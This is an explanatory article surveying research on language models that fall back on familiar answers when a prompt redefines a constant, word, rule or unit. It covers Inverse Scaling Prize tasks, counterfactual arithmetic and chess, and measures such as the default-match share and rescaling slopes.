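# Language models reverting to default answers under counterfactual and inverted instructions

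## What counts as reverting to a default answer?

A language model reverts to a default answer when the prompt sets an unusual meaning, rule or goal and the model answers as if the usual one still held. For example, one test item redefines π as 462 and then asks for its first digit. The right answer is 4, and a model that answers 3 has reverted to the usual value of π. The item comes from Redefine, a task in a public contest described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023). The strongest current models rarely get the task wrong. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra follows the stated meaning on 99.8% of the items, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash does so on only 63.0%. Guessing between the two options would give about 50%.

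McKenzie and colleagues attribute such errors to a conflict between the prompt and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights carry what the model learned from a very large body of text, in which π begins with 3. The prompt and the weights usually agree, and then nobody can tell which of them produced the answer. Here they disagree, and the model gets the item right only if it follows the prompt.

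A model's prior is its expectation from training, before it takes the prompt into account. The stated premise is the meaning, rule or goal that the prompt explicitly sets. The default answer is the one that would be right under the usual meaning, rule or goal. Reversion is an error in which the model gives the default answer when the stated premise calls for a different one.

An answer counts as reverting only if the prompt contains the premise the model should have followed. Wu and Xiao also tested questions about commercial contracts, including one that limits the word "Trademarks" to the names in an exhibit. They asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not in the exhibit. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra answered incorrectly without the definition and correctly with it. The incorrect answer relied on the ordinary meaning of "Trademarks", but it doesn't count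 as reverting because the prompt didn't instruct the model to depart from that meaning.

A prompt can also conflict with itself. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to treat one word as if it were another, for example to use "letter" for "mouse". Averaged over 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the substitute word from 0% to 59% in sentences where the original word would normally fit. Adding one sentence that used the original word in its ordinary sense was enough to make the model prefer the original word again. A default answer in that case has some support in the prompt, so it is weaker evidence about the prior than the 3 in the π item.

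### Four failures that resemble reversion

The definition describes an output, and several other things can go wrong that lower the same score or even produce the same wrong answer.

A model may give the default answer because it misunderstood the premise. Someone who does not know what "base 9" means will add in base 10, and a better explanation would fix the error. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate this case from the rest. It gave well-known puzzles with one condition changed to reasoning models, which are trained to write out extended reasoning before they answer. A second language model read the opening paragraphs of each solution and marked whether the changed condition appeared there. Qwen3-32B, in its reasoning mode, registered the condition in about 96% of its attempts but reached the right answer in only 38% of those. The marking may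 have been lenient, since only part of the reasoning had to reflect the condition, but misreading can still explain little of that failure.

A model may get a changed task wrong because the task is harder, rather than because it reverted to the default. In base 9, 27 + 62 makes 100. A model that answers 89 has added in base 10, which is the default answer, while a model that answers 101 has probably followed the premise and lost track of a carry. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), who used this kind of sum in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, concede that the original and changed tasks are hard to match in difficulty. Base 11, for example, needs an extra digit. Naming a note of a familiar tune in an unfamiliar key may require recalling the note in the usual key and then transposing it.

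One way to avoid this problem is to make the variant easier than the original. Jang and colleagues altered the rabbit puzzle behind the Fibonacci sequence, in which a pair of rabbits breeds and the population grows each month, by making the first pair "permanently infertile". The population never changes, so there is nothing to compute. The model in their example interpreted the condition as "temporarily infertile" and produced the usual sequence.

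A model can also fail an item by refusing, for example by replying that π is a fixed constant and declining to go on. This is not a default answer, but a scorer who records only right and wrong will not distinguish the two. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests when models should decline to answer from a supplied text, avoids this by labeling refusals separately. Refusal is sometimes the right response in that test, such as when the question asks for a price that the text does not disclose.

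Reversion is hardest to distinguish from cases where the model treats the instruction as the user's mistake. Jang and colleagues report a puzzle whose text states that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem (the classic puzzle of moving discs between pegs). The model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi, which is the same output reversion would produce. The inference has some basis, since people do make mistakes and helpful readers often correct them without comment.

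Experimenters can test whether a model errs because it suspects a slip in the problem by telling it that there is none. Jang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B on altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Among attempts in which the model had registered the changed condition, accuracy rose from 33% to between 38% and 45%, depending on the wording of the assurance, compared with 75% on the original problems. The margins of error are around 7 points, so the smaller gains may be noise. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tried a similar assurance, telling models that the problem was correct and should be taken literally. Mistral-Large-2's score rose from 18.1 to 23.4 on altered problems but fell from 62.4 to 55.7 on the originals. Suspected slips therefore seem to account for some but not most of the errors on these tests, though a model may disregard the assurance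 just as it disregarded the first instruction.

### Paired tasks, comprehension checks and the default-match share

In their basic design, Wu, Qiu and colleagues treat a task as a function that takes an input *x* and a "world" *w*, the conditions under which the task runs, and returns an answer. For ordinary addition, *w* includes base 10. The experimenter creates a counterfactual variant by changing one condition in *w* while keeping the input and general procedure the same, then compares the model's accuracy on the two versions. In another task, the variant uses ThonPy, a fictional programming language identical to Python except that it numbers list positions from 1 instead of 0. If the original and the variant are equally hard, a drop in accuracy measures how much the model's skill depends on the usual conditions.

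To test for misunderstanding, the same study adds a comprehension check, a much simpler question whose answer also differs between the two worlds. For base 9, the model must give the next number when counting, such as 10 after 8. For ThonPy, it must give item 4 of the string "qrstu", which is "t" in ThonPy and "u" in Python. A model that passes can apply the changed premise in at least one simple case.

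A model that passes a check on the premise may still not use it in the main task. In 2023, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to draw objects upside down and checked whether it understood by having it include a straight line that should have moved with the flip. GPT-4 placed the line correctly but in some cases left the object the right way up. A failed check doesn't show that the model misunderstood the premise, either. Even the string question requires the model to run a small program, and it may know the rule but make a mistake running it.

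Neither accuracy nor the check reveals which wrong answers the model gave. For that, researchers count how many of the errors on the variant equal the default answer. This default-match share is

default-match share = errors equal to the default answer ÷ all errors on the variant.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) provide a clear case in *CounterCount*. They had an image generator produce realistic pictures of familiar things and then edit them to show an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. They then asked 16 models that take images as input to count the parts. The conflicting information came from the image and not from an instruction, but the design is the same. The models' mean accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the edited pictures were not much harder to count. On the edited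 pictures, 39.1% of the models' answers gave the usual number and 11.4% gave some other wrong number, so 77% of the errors were default answers.

The share of errors that match the default should be compared with the share expected if the model had no pull toward it. The main questions in *CounterCount* had four options, so if the usual number was one of the three wrong ones, random errors would match it a third of the time. When the models had to supply the number themselves, accuracy was 46.8% and 39.3% of answers gave the usual number, or 74% of errors. This is stronger evidence of reverting, because a random miscount could produce many more numbers than the three wrong options.

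When a question has only two options, the share of errors that match the default is uninformative. In Redefine, the only wrong option is the default, so every error matches it. Accuracy is then evidence of reverting only if it falls clearly below the 50% expected from guessing. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that models that correctly said "yes" every time to questions such as whether a normal animal has four legs were right on only 25% of the altered pictures, where the answer was always "no". A bias toward "yes" could also explain this result. Alzahrani and colleagues left yes/no questions out of their own test because such models tend to answer "yes" whatever the picture shows.

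An older measure, related to the share, comes from question-answering experiments that replaced a name or date in a supplied passage and checked whether the model still gave the original one. The memorization ratio in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) divides the number of original answers by the total number of original and substitute answers. It excludes all other answers, so it compares the two sources of information directly but does not show how often the model gave neither answer. The ratio also assumes that the model knew the original answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that when the model may not have known it, the ratio cannot distinguish one kind of behaviour from another. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) addresses this by testing only questions that the model answered correctly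 before the change.

The default-match share can also miss reversions. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) traces many errors on altered mathematics problems to a familiar technique that no longer suits the problem. Applied to changed numbers or conditions, that technique may produce an answer that is correct for neither the original problem nor the new one. The model has reverted to a default method, but its answer counts as an ordinary mistake. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) therefore examines the solution steps as well as the final answer, and finds that recalled solutions and needless elaboration dominate the errors on its altered puzzles.

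### An invented example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions under the usual rule and gets 95 right. It then answers the same 100 questions under a clearly stated, changed rule and gets 60 right. Of its 40 wrong answers, 30 match the correct answers under the usual rule.

The 95% score shows that the model can do the familiar task and nearly always gives the default answer when it is correct. It doesn't show whether the model recalls the answer or calculates it, since both give the same result under the usual rule. A high score on the familiar task therefore predicts little about how the model will do when the rule changes. In *CounterCount*, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but reached 47.5% on the edited ones, behind the open model Gemma-4-31B at 64.6%.

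If the answers are not easy to guess, the 60% means that the model often applies the changed rule. The 35-point gap between this and the first figure does not alone show reversion, because any of the four look-alikes could also produce it.

Of the model's 40 errors, 30 match the default answer, so the default-match share is 75%. If the answers are free numbers, careless errors would seldom match the default, and 30 matches are strong evidence that the model applied the usual rule. With four options, about 13 errors would match by chance. With two, all 40 should match, because the default is the only wrong option, and a count of 30 would mean that the other 10 were refusals or unreadable replies. The share is a proportion of errors, so it doesn't measure how often the model reverts. A model that made only two errors, both default answers, would have a share of 100% but hardly ever revert.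 The relevant figure for how common reversion is here is 30 out of 100 questions.

The memorization ratio for the same results is 30 ÷ (30 + 60), or 33%, which makes the same behaviour seem much milder. Comparing studies therefore requires checking their denominators first.

A comprehension check affects how strongly the 30 default answers support a finding of reversion. Misunderstanding can hardly explain them if the model passes the check on 98 of the 100 questions, but it could explain all of them if the model passes on only 70. The check doesn't show whether the model gave default answers because it suspected the rule was a mistake. To test that, the experimenter would have to run the variant again with an assurance that the rule is intentional. If the number of default answers then dropped from 30 to 5, most of the original 30 had been attempts to help by correcting a supposed mistake.

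### Judges and rewards

The same error matters more when the language model is acting as a judge. A judge scores or compares outputs, or the behaviour of an agent (a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal), against stated criteria. Jang and colleagues used a judge to decide whether free-form puzzle answers matched the reference solution.

A judge's scores can also train an agent. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. Anthropic had trained some of the models in McKenzie and colleagues' contest this way, with rewards from a separate model that predicts which text people prefer. A judge with written criteria can also supply the reward, and the criteria are then a stated premise like any other. For example, a user might want a chess program that loses gracefully to beginners.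 If the judge is given that goal but still scores winning moves highest, the training produces a program that wins.

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) gives some reason to take the possibility seriously in work close to judging. It studied models that label texts according to a supplied definition, and found that most of the errors they made without the definition persisted once they had it. Three rounds of examples, the definition and a request to reconsider corrected only 18.7%. A persistent labelling error need not be a default answer in the strict sense, however. The same models also shifted their labels systematically when the experimenters gave them a related but mismatched definition, as one would expect if they were applying the supplied criteria literally.

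## What happens when a familiar word, phrase or quantity is redefined, and do larger models do better?

The Inverse Scaling Prize, the 2022 contest that produced the π item, sought tasks on which larger language models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. This is unusual because models with more parameters and more training text do better at most tasks. Redefinitions are a natural place to look for inverse scaling because a larger model has learned the usual meaning of π more firmly, and that meaning is wrong when π is redefined.

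### Five tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize

Each entrant submitted at least 300 test items, with plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on them. McKenzie and colleagues received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes, as no entry met the criteria for a second prize or the grand prize. To check that entrants had not just found quirks of GPT-3, the organisers also ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. Training these models took about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs, or arithmetic operations.

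Most of the models had only been pretrained to predict the next piece of a text, without further training to follow instructions. In the five tasks below, the organisers compared the probabilities a model gave to two supplied answers and counted the more probable one as its choice, rather than having it write out an answer. Guessing would therefore score 50%.

An entrant could produce inverse scaling by marking right answers as wrong. To check for this, the organisers paid workers to answer at least 50 items from every winning task. The workers agreed with the entrants' labels on 98% to 100% of these items, so people found them easy.

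In Resisting Correction, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, after two examples of faithful copying. The sentence contains a slip, such as "prios" for "priors", which the model has to copy too. Small models usually did so, while larger ones corrected the slip more often. In some series (sets of models that differ mainly in size), accuracy rose again near the largest sizes, but only DeepMind's Chinchilla did better at its largest size than at its smallest. The decline was steeper in two series with extra training meant to make them more helpful, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The organisers did not put the items into the dialogue format intended for the Anthropic models, which may have contributed.

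In Memo Trap, the model must give a well-known phrase a new ending. One item calls for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow", where the default answer is "fonder". Accuracy fell steadily with model size in most series, and in every series the largest model scored lower than the smallest. GPT-4 scored below 50% and below all the GPT-3 models, according to results the organisers received privately after the contest.

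Redefine contains the π item and similar questions, such as one that tells the model to treat 5+15 as a text string and asks for its first digit. The correct answer is 5, rather than 2, the first digit of the sum. The trends were noisy, but in every model series the smallest model scored above 50% and the largest scored lower than the smallest. In more than half of the series, the largest model scored at or below 50%.

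In Pattern Match Suppression, the model must continue a sequence of two alternating symbols, "but ending unexpectedly". After A, B, A, B, A, the right answer is another A. Nearly every model failed almost every time. Among the larger models, only GPT-4 and OpenAI's further-trained GPT-3 series got any items right. These failures are weaker evidence about the prior than the π item, because the prompt contains the pattern the model has to break.

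NeQA takes ordinary multiple-choice questions and inserts the word "not". One item reads "A beagle is not a type of", with the options "dog" and "pigeon". Small models scored about 50%. Many model series fell below that beyond roughly 10²² FLOPs, because they had learned enough to connect beagles with dogs but still ignored the "not". NeQA tests whether one short word can reverse a model's answer, which is simpler than the other four tasks because nothing is redefined.

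### Confidence in the wrong code

Once accuracy reaches zero, as it nearly did in Pattern Match Suppression, it cannot show whether still larger models are getting worse, but the probabilities that models assign to the answers can. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) used these probabilities to study redefinitions in Python.

Python lets a programmer swap the names of two built-in functions. Normally `len` measures length and `print` displays a value. After the line `len, print = print, len`, each name does the other's job, so displaying the length of *x* now requires `len(print(x))` instead of `print(len(x))`. The experimenters took 1,000 functions from public code on GitHub, each with a short description of what it does, and placed a line of this kind above each one. They then compared the probability that a model gave to the original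 code, which the swap had made wrong, with the probability it gave to a version with the two names exchanged to match.

Every model always gave the original, wrong code a higher probability than the correct code, so accuracy was zero. Larger models in Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3 families favoured the wrong code more strongly. The correlation between the logarithm of model size and the logarithm of the loss, which rises as the correct answer becomes less probable, was 0.94 for OPT and 0.97 for GPT-3. Salesforce's CodeGen models, which specialise in code, changed little with size. Each family had only a few sizes, so the correlations are less reliable than they look.

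Python's rules leave no doubt about the right answer here, whereas "unexpectedly" leaves some. But the original code was public, and the models may have seen some of it word for word in training. That would make it more probable relative to the altered version, whatever the models had learned about `len`.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also showed chat models from early 2023 both versions together and asked which was correct. Anthropic's two models chose the correct version 10% to 18% of the time, and the larger did better. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4 chose it less than 4% of the time. Guessing would have given about 50%, so these models too were following the usual meanings, even though they were asked directly for correct code.

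### Do still larger models recover?

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the contest's 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Six tasks showed a U-shaped pattern, in which accuracy fell as models grew and then rose again. Four still showed inverse scaling, and on one, accuracy rose throughout.

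The table gives PaLM's accuracy, in percent, on the five tasks above. The last two columns are for the 540-billion-parameter model when the prompt included one solved example, first without written-out reasoning and then with it.

| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | 540 billion, one solved item | 540 billion, solved item with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
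| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 57.8 | 82.5 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 69.1 | 71.4 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 24.4 | 52.2 |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | 52.7 | 89.0 |

Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA are classed as U-shaped, but on all three the largest PaLM model still scored below the smallest. Scores on Redefine, the task that tests redefinition most directly, did not turn upward as models grew, so the reply confirmed the contest's finding on redefinition and extended it to a larger model.

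Adding one solved item, or demonstration, to the prompt affected results more than model size did. All four tasks that had still shown inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat. Redefine became flat, with every size of PaLM scoring between 65% and 69%, so the demonstration removed the decline without giving the larger models an advantage.

The choice of demonstration can greatly affect scores. In the main test, Wei and colleagues paired each item with a different solved item drawn at random from the same task. They also ran a version that used one fixed demonstration for the whole task. On Pattern Match Suppression, the largest PaLM scored 24.4% with the random demonstrations and 0.2% with the fixed one.

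It is also unclear how a demonstration helps. PaLM was trained to continue text, and in ordinary text a line redefining π as 462 could easily be a joke or an error. A solved example shows that the answer should follow the redefinition. The improvement therefore suggests that the models failed some of the earlier items because the task was unclear, and could have applied the premise if it had been clear.

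### Explanations for the fall and the recovery

Wei and colleagues suggest that the U shape arises because each task contains an easier "distractor task" whose answer is wrong for the real one. In NeQA, the distractor is answering the question without the "not", and in Redefine, it is using the symbol's ordinary meaning. On this account, a small model can do neither task and guesses. A medium-sized model can do only the distractor, so it is wrong more often than if it had guessed. A large model can do both and chooses the real task. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it. They note that measuring how well models do the distractor alone would not be conclusive, because being able to do it might help with the real task as well as interfere.

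The account fits NeQA well, since small models scored about 50% there. It fits Resisting Correction and Redefine less well, because the smallest PaLM scored 92.6% and 71.5% respectively, far above chance. It probably hadn't understood the instructions better than the larger models. A model that has only weakly learned the spelling of "priors" can easily copy "prios", and a model that tends to repeat recent text may answer 4 because 462 is in the prompt.

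McKenzie and colleagues classify Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and Redefine as "strong prior" tasks. They attribute the fall in accuracy to larger models relying more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. If they are right, small models scored well because they had little prior learning to override, and larger models did worse without having lost a skill.

If that is right, more training text should have the same effect as more parameters. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) checked this with the Pythia models, whose developers had saved copies throughout pretraining. The eight models ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tested each model at eight points during pretraining.

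On Memo Trap and Pattern Match Suppression, accuracy fell as training went on, and fell faster in the larger models. A model of fixed size can therefore get worse at following an unusual instruction as it trains on more ordinary text. On Redefine, accuracy fell only in the two largest models. On Resisting Correction, it fell only in the largest, which had been among the best at the task until then. NeQA showed no clear pattern.

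These results favour the strong-prior explanation for Memo Trap, where the default is a phrase the model memorises during training. They do not rule out the distractor-task explanation, because a model could also learn the distractor task gradually during training. Michaelov and Bergen chose their tasks from those on which larger models were already known to do worse, so their results do not show whether performance commonly declines during training on other tasks.

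### Redefined constants and units

The π item has only two possible answers and needs no calculation. Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) built a more demanding version in *Pitfalls of Scale*. They redefined 15 constants, including π, the speed of light and zero, as well as the conversions between 16 pairs of units.

A constant's new value could be near the real one (π as 4.5), far from it (π as 500) or impossible (π as −10). A constant could also take the value of another constant. In the mild version of this swap, π became the golden ratio (about 1.6), and in the extreme version it became Planck's constant, which is more than 30 orders of magnitude smaller than π. Units had the same three levels of change but no swaps, so a minute could have 100 seconds, 500 million seconds or −50 seconds.

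The questions also had three levels of difficulty. The easiest usually asked for a constant's first digit, the middle level asked for a short calculation such as π times 3, and the hardest required several steps, such as finding the Earth's surface area. For units, the prompt gave the number of seconds in one minute, so the easiest question asked for the number in two. A harder one asked how many seconds a runner needs for a marathon at a given speed per minute.

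Stringli and colleagues tested 19 models from the Llama, Mistral, Claude, Cohere Command and Amazon Titan families. The prompt either contained the question alone, added solved examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. They used both free-response and multiple-choice formats. They sorted the answers after each redefinition into correct answers, default answers, which they call "anchored", and all others, including blanks and refusals.

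There are 15 constants, so each percentage for a given model, redefinition and question level is based on 15 answers. The table below converts the percentages back into counts for the hardest questions. It covers free-form answers given without solved examples, from the model families whose sizes are public.

| Model | Right before redefinition (of 15) | Default answers, impossible value | Default answers, extreme swap |
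|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 70B | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 405B | 11 | 4 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 8 | 8 | 11 |

After the extreme swap, default answers became more common with model size in both families. The easier questions didn't show the same steady rise. When the constants took impossible values, neither Llama 8B nor Llama 405B gave any default answers on the easiest question.

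Default answers rose on the hard questions partly because Llama 8B could solve fewer of the original problems than Llama 405B, and a model can hardly give the default answer to a problem it could not solve in its original form. But default answers also rose relative to the number of originals each model solved, from 3 against 8 for Llama 8B to 8 against 11 for Llama 405B.

Stringli and colleagues emphasise that, across the 19 models, those that did better on the hard original questions gave more default answers after a swap (the correlation was about 0.67 when models answered freely). They conclude that more capable reasoners stick more firmly to what they have learned. Here too, some positive correlation would arise anyway, because weak models make other mistakes instead of giving the default answer.

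Some of the hard questions also have a doubtful answer key. One prompt sets π to −10, then asks for the Earth's surface area without mentioning π again. A sensible reader could give the usual figure, because changing what π stands for does not change the size of the planet. McKenzie and colleagues could cite near-perfect human agreement for their items, but Stringli and colleagues did not test people on these. The first-digit questions are cleaner evidence of reversion, and their results differ by model family. After the extreme swap, Mistral Large gave 10 default answers and Mistral 7B gave 5, while Llama 405B gave 4 and Llama 8B gave 3.

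The answer format made a large difference. On the hard questions after the extreme swap, Llama 405B gave the default 8 times out of 15 when it answered freely and 14 times when it chose from a list, probably because the list showed the default answer next to the right one. The prompt mattered less. The rate of default answers in this condition differed by about 16 percentage points on average between the best and worst of the three prompts, or two to three answers out of 15. Solved examples gave the lowest rate for half of the models, while asking for step-by-step reasoning did not consistently help.

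Models reverted to default answers less often when units were redefined than when constants were, possibly because their training included less calculation with conversion factors. The largest Llama and Mistral models again gave more default answers than the smallest.

Stringli and colleagues write in their abstract that performance gets worse with scale and that "false confidence" rises. Both claims need qualifying. They report in the results section that larger models also gave more correct answers after a redefinition. Correct and default answers can both increase with scale because small models make more errors of other kinds.

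The claim about confidence is based on how often models refused, since the experimenters did not ask them how sure they were. Among the answers that were neither correct nor defaults, refusals made up 56% for Llama 8B, 39% for Llama 70B and 1% for Llama 405B when the models answered freely without solved examples. The Mistral family did not follow this pattern, with 7%, 18% and 16% from smallest to largest. A refusal is also not always a sign of caution. Llama 8B's share fell to 2% when the prompt included solved examples, so its refusals seem to have been a response to the odd request rather than to the difficulty of the sums. A larger model that refuses less may just be more likely to accept the premise.

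### How far does an answer move?

These experiments sort each answer into a category. Quantities allow a finer measure, because a model may move its answer in the right direction but not far enough. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (September 2026), Tan, Feng and colleagues measured this with eight models that take video and text as input.

The models had to answer questions such as how fast an object in a video is moving. The video alone doesn't determine the speed, because a small ball near the camera can look the same as a large ball far away. The prompt supplies a reference, such as the ball's diameter, and the right answer is proportional to it. Tan and colleagues multiplied every real-world quantity in the prompt by the same factor, α, which they varied from 0.01 to 100. The new prompt still fits the video, and the right answer is also multiplied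 by α.

For each question they plotted the logarithm of the model's answer against the logarithm of α and fitted a straight line. Its slope is

slope = change in log(answer) ÷ change in log(α).

Multiplying the supplied scale by α then multiplies the answer by α raised to the power of the slope. A slope of 1 means the model follows the reference fully, and a slope of 0 means it ignores the reference and answers from its expectations about the object.

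Suppose a prompt says that a ball in a video is 5 cm wide, and a model correctly answers that it moves at 1 metre per second. If the prompt gives the width as 50 cm instead, the right answer is 10 metres per second. A model with a slope of 0.7 will answer about 5 metres per second, since 10 to the power of 0.7 is 5.0. That answer is neither right nor the default, so a count of default answers would not detect the pull towards the default.

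Over 159 questions, the models' median slopes ranged from 0.69 to 0.94. Four of the eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, had medians close to 0.7, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest. Slopes varied widely between questions, and between a sixth and two fifths of the questions, depending on the model, had a slope below 0.5. Every model was most accurate at the true scale and got worse as the scale moved away from it in either direction.

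The difference in results between types of video suggests that the models' priors about object size influence their answers. Across all the models, the median slope was 0.42 on ordinary internet footage and 0.93 on clips with the background removed. Objects are easier to recognise in real scenes, and a model that recognises a billiard ball has a strong prior for its size.

The prior may not account for all of the shortfall, however. In a control with two of the models, the experimenters changed only the unit, not the scale, for example by writing 10 mm instead of 1 cm. The answers should have stayed the same, but only 13% to 30% did, and 40% to 58% changed by more than a factor of two. Models that have this much trouble with unfamiliar units may also have trouble with unfamiliar magnitudes.

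Consistency within the prompt also matters. Some questions supply the distance to the camera as well as the reference. When Tan and colleagues rescaled only the reference in these questions, the prompt contradicted itself, and the median slope of the open model Qwen3-VL-8B was 0.14. The slope was 0.76 when they rescaled everything together. From the first result alone, one could wrongly conclude that the model almost ignores its instructions.

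Models can also keep to a word's familiar meaning after it has been redefined. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, the models that changed their labels to suit a mismatched definition still stayed fairly close to the concept they had learned in training. The choice of definition affected the results more than the choice of model did.

### What holds about size

Among pretrained models of 2022 and earlier, with up to about 10²³ FLOPs of training, larger models reverted more on Memo Trap and Redefine. This is the firmest finding about size because it held across models from several developers. On Redefine, performance kept declining up to PaLM's 540 billion parameters, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, unless the prompt included a demonstration. But larger models of the same generation did better with flipped labels, where the examples in the prompt mark positive reviews as negative and the model has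 to do the same.

GPT-6 Astra made almost no errors on Redefine in Wu and Xiao's 2026 test, whereas the largest PaLM had scored below 50%, so the decline on this task did not continue indefinitely. Size may have contributed to the improvement, but so may years of changes in training, including training to follow instructions and to reason before answering. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another recent model, still made many errors in the same test.

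Among the Llama 3 and Mistral models that Stringli and colleagues tested in early 2025, the largest gave more default answers than the smallest on hard, multi-step questions, but also more correct answers overall. A newer model could give fewer default answers and more correct ones. On the hard questions after the extreme swap, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 9 default answers out of 15 and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave 6, although the successor solved slightly more of the original questions.

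The rescaling test of September 2026 shows no steady effect of size. The three Qwen3-VL models had median slopes of 0.71 at 8 billion parameters, 0.83 at 32 billion and 0.71 at 235 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic had by then released stronger models than those tested, so the slopes may understate what the best systems could do at the time. The results still show that a model can follow a redefinition partially, and that a version almost 30 times larger may not follow it any more closely.

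## Can models apply changed rules of arithmetic, games and science?

Unlike redefining π, which changes a single value, adding in another base or playing chess from a new starting position changes a procedure, and the model has to apply the change at every step. Wu and colleagues studied such changes in 2023 with 11 tasks, each in its usual form and in one or more counterfactual variants. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM-2. GPT-4 was the strongest overall, but it did worse on every variant than on the usual form of the same task.

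The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent. The prompts included an instruction to reason step by step, except for the task of writing programs. Where a task had several variants, the table shows one. The last column is the comprehension check for that variant.

| Task | Changed condition | Usual form | Variant | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
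| Working out what a program prints | List positions start at 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Writing a program | List positions start at 1 | 82.5 | 40.5 | – |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | Verb comes last | 76.0 | 66.0 | 95.0 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Placing objects in a room | East and west swapped | 98.0 | 23.0 | 100.0 |
| Drawing an object | Upside down | 86.0 | 51.0 | 99.0 |
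| Fingering guitar chords | Lowest string tuned to D | 42.5 | 25.8 | 100.0 |
| Naming a note of a melody | Keys other than C major | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Judging a chess opening | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Rule for numbers inverted | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

In SET, three cards form a set if each attribute, such as colour or shape, is the same on all three or different on all three. Under the inverted rule, two cards must show the same number of symbols and the third a different number.

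GPT-4 passed most of the comprehension checks almost perfectly, so misunderstanding explains little of these drops. The drops range from 10 points for finding the subject and verb to 75 points for placing objects.

### Adding in base 9

Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. In 27 + 62, the right-hand column is 7 + 2, which makes nine. Base 9 writes nine as 10, so the column gets a 0 and the 1 carries over. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, which also makes nine and gives another 0 and another carry, so the answer is 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this, since 27 stands for 25 (2 × 9 + 7), 62 stands for 56 (6 × 9 + 2), and 25 + 56 is 81, which base 9 writes as 100. The default base-10 answer, 89, can't be a base-9 number because it contains the digit 9.

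Wu and colleagues used 1,000 sums in each base. For bases other than 10, they kept only sums whose answers differ from the base-10 answers. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

| Prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request to reason | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Request to reason step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
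| The same, with 1 worked example | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| The same, with 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Comprehension check (counting) | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

When it was not asked to reason, GPT-4 got every base-10 sum right but fewer than a quarter of the base-9 sums, although it answered nine out of ten counting questions in base 9 correctly. Claude 1.3's accuracy fell from 99.8% in base 10 to 0.2% in base 9. But Claude also failed more than half of the counting questions in base 9, so it may not have understood the change of base.

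### Chess and compass directions

In the chess task, GPT-4 judged whether the first four moves of a game, two by each side, were legal. In the variant, knights and bishops swap starting squares. GPT-4 named the new starting squares correctly every time, but its accuracy on the openings was 53.6% with reasoning and 50.0% without it, compared with 50% for guessing.

This result shows that GPT-4 could not use the new arrangement, but it does not establish that the model used the old one. Wu and colleagues chose openings that are legal under only one of the two arrangements, so a model that always gave the answer that was correct under the old arrangement would score far below 50%. A score near 50% could come from mixing answers based on the old and new arrangements, from guessing, or from answering "no" every time.

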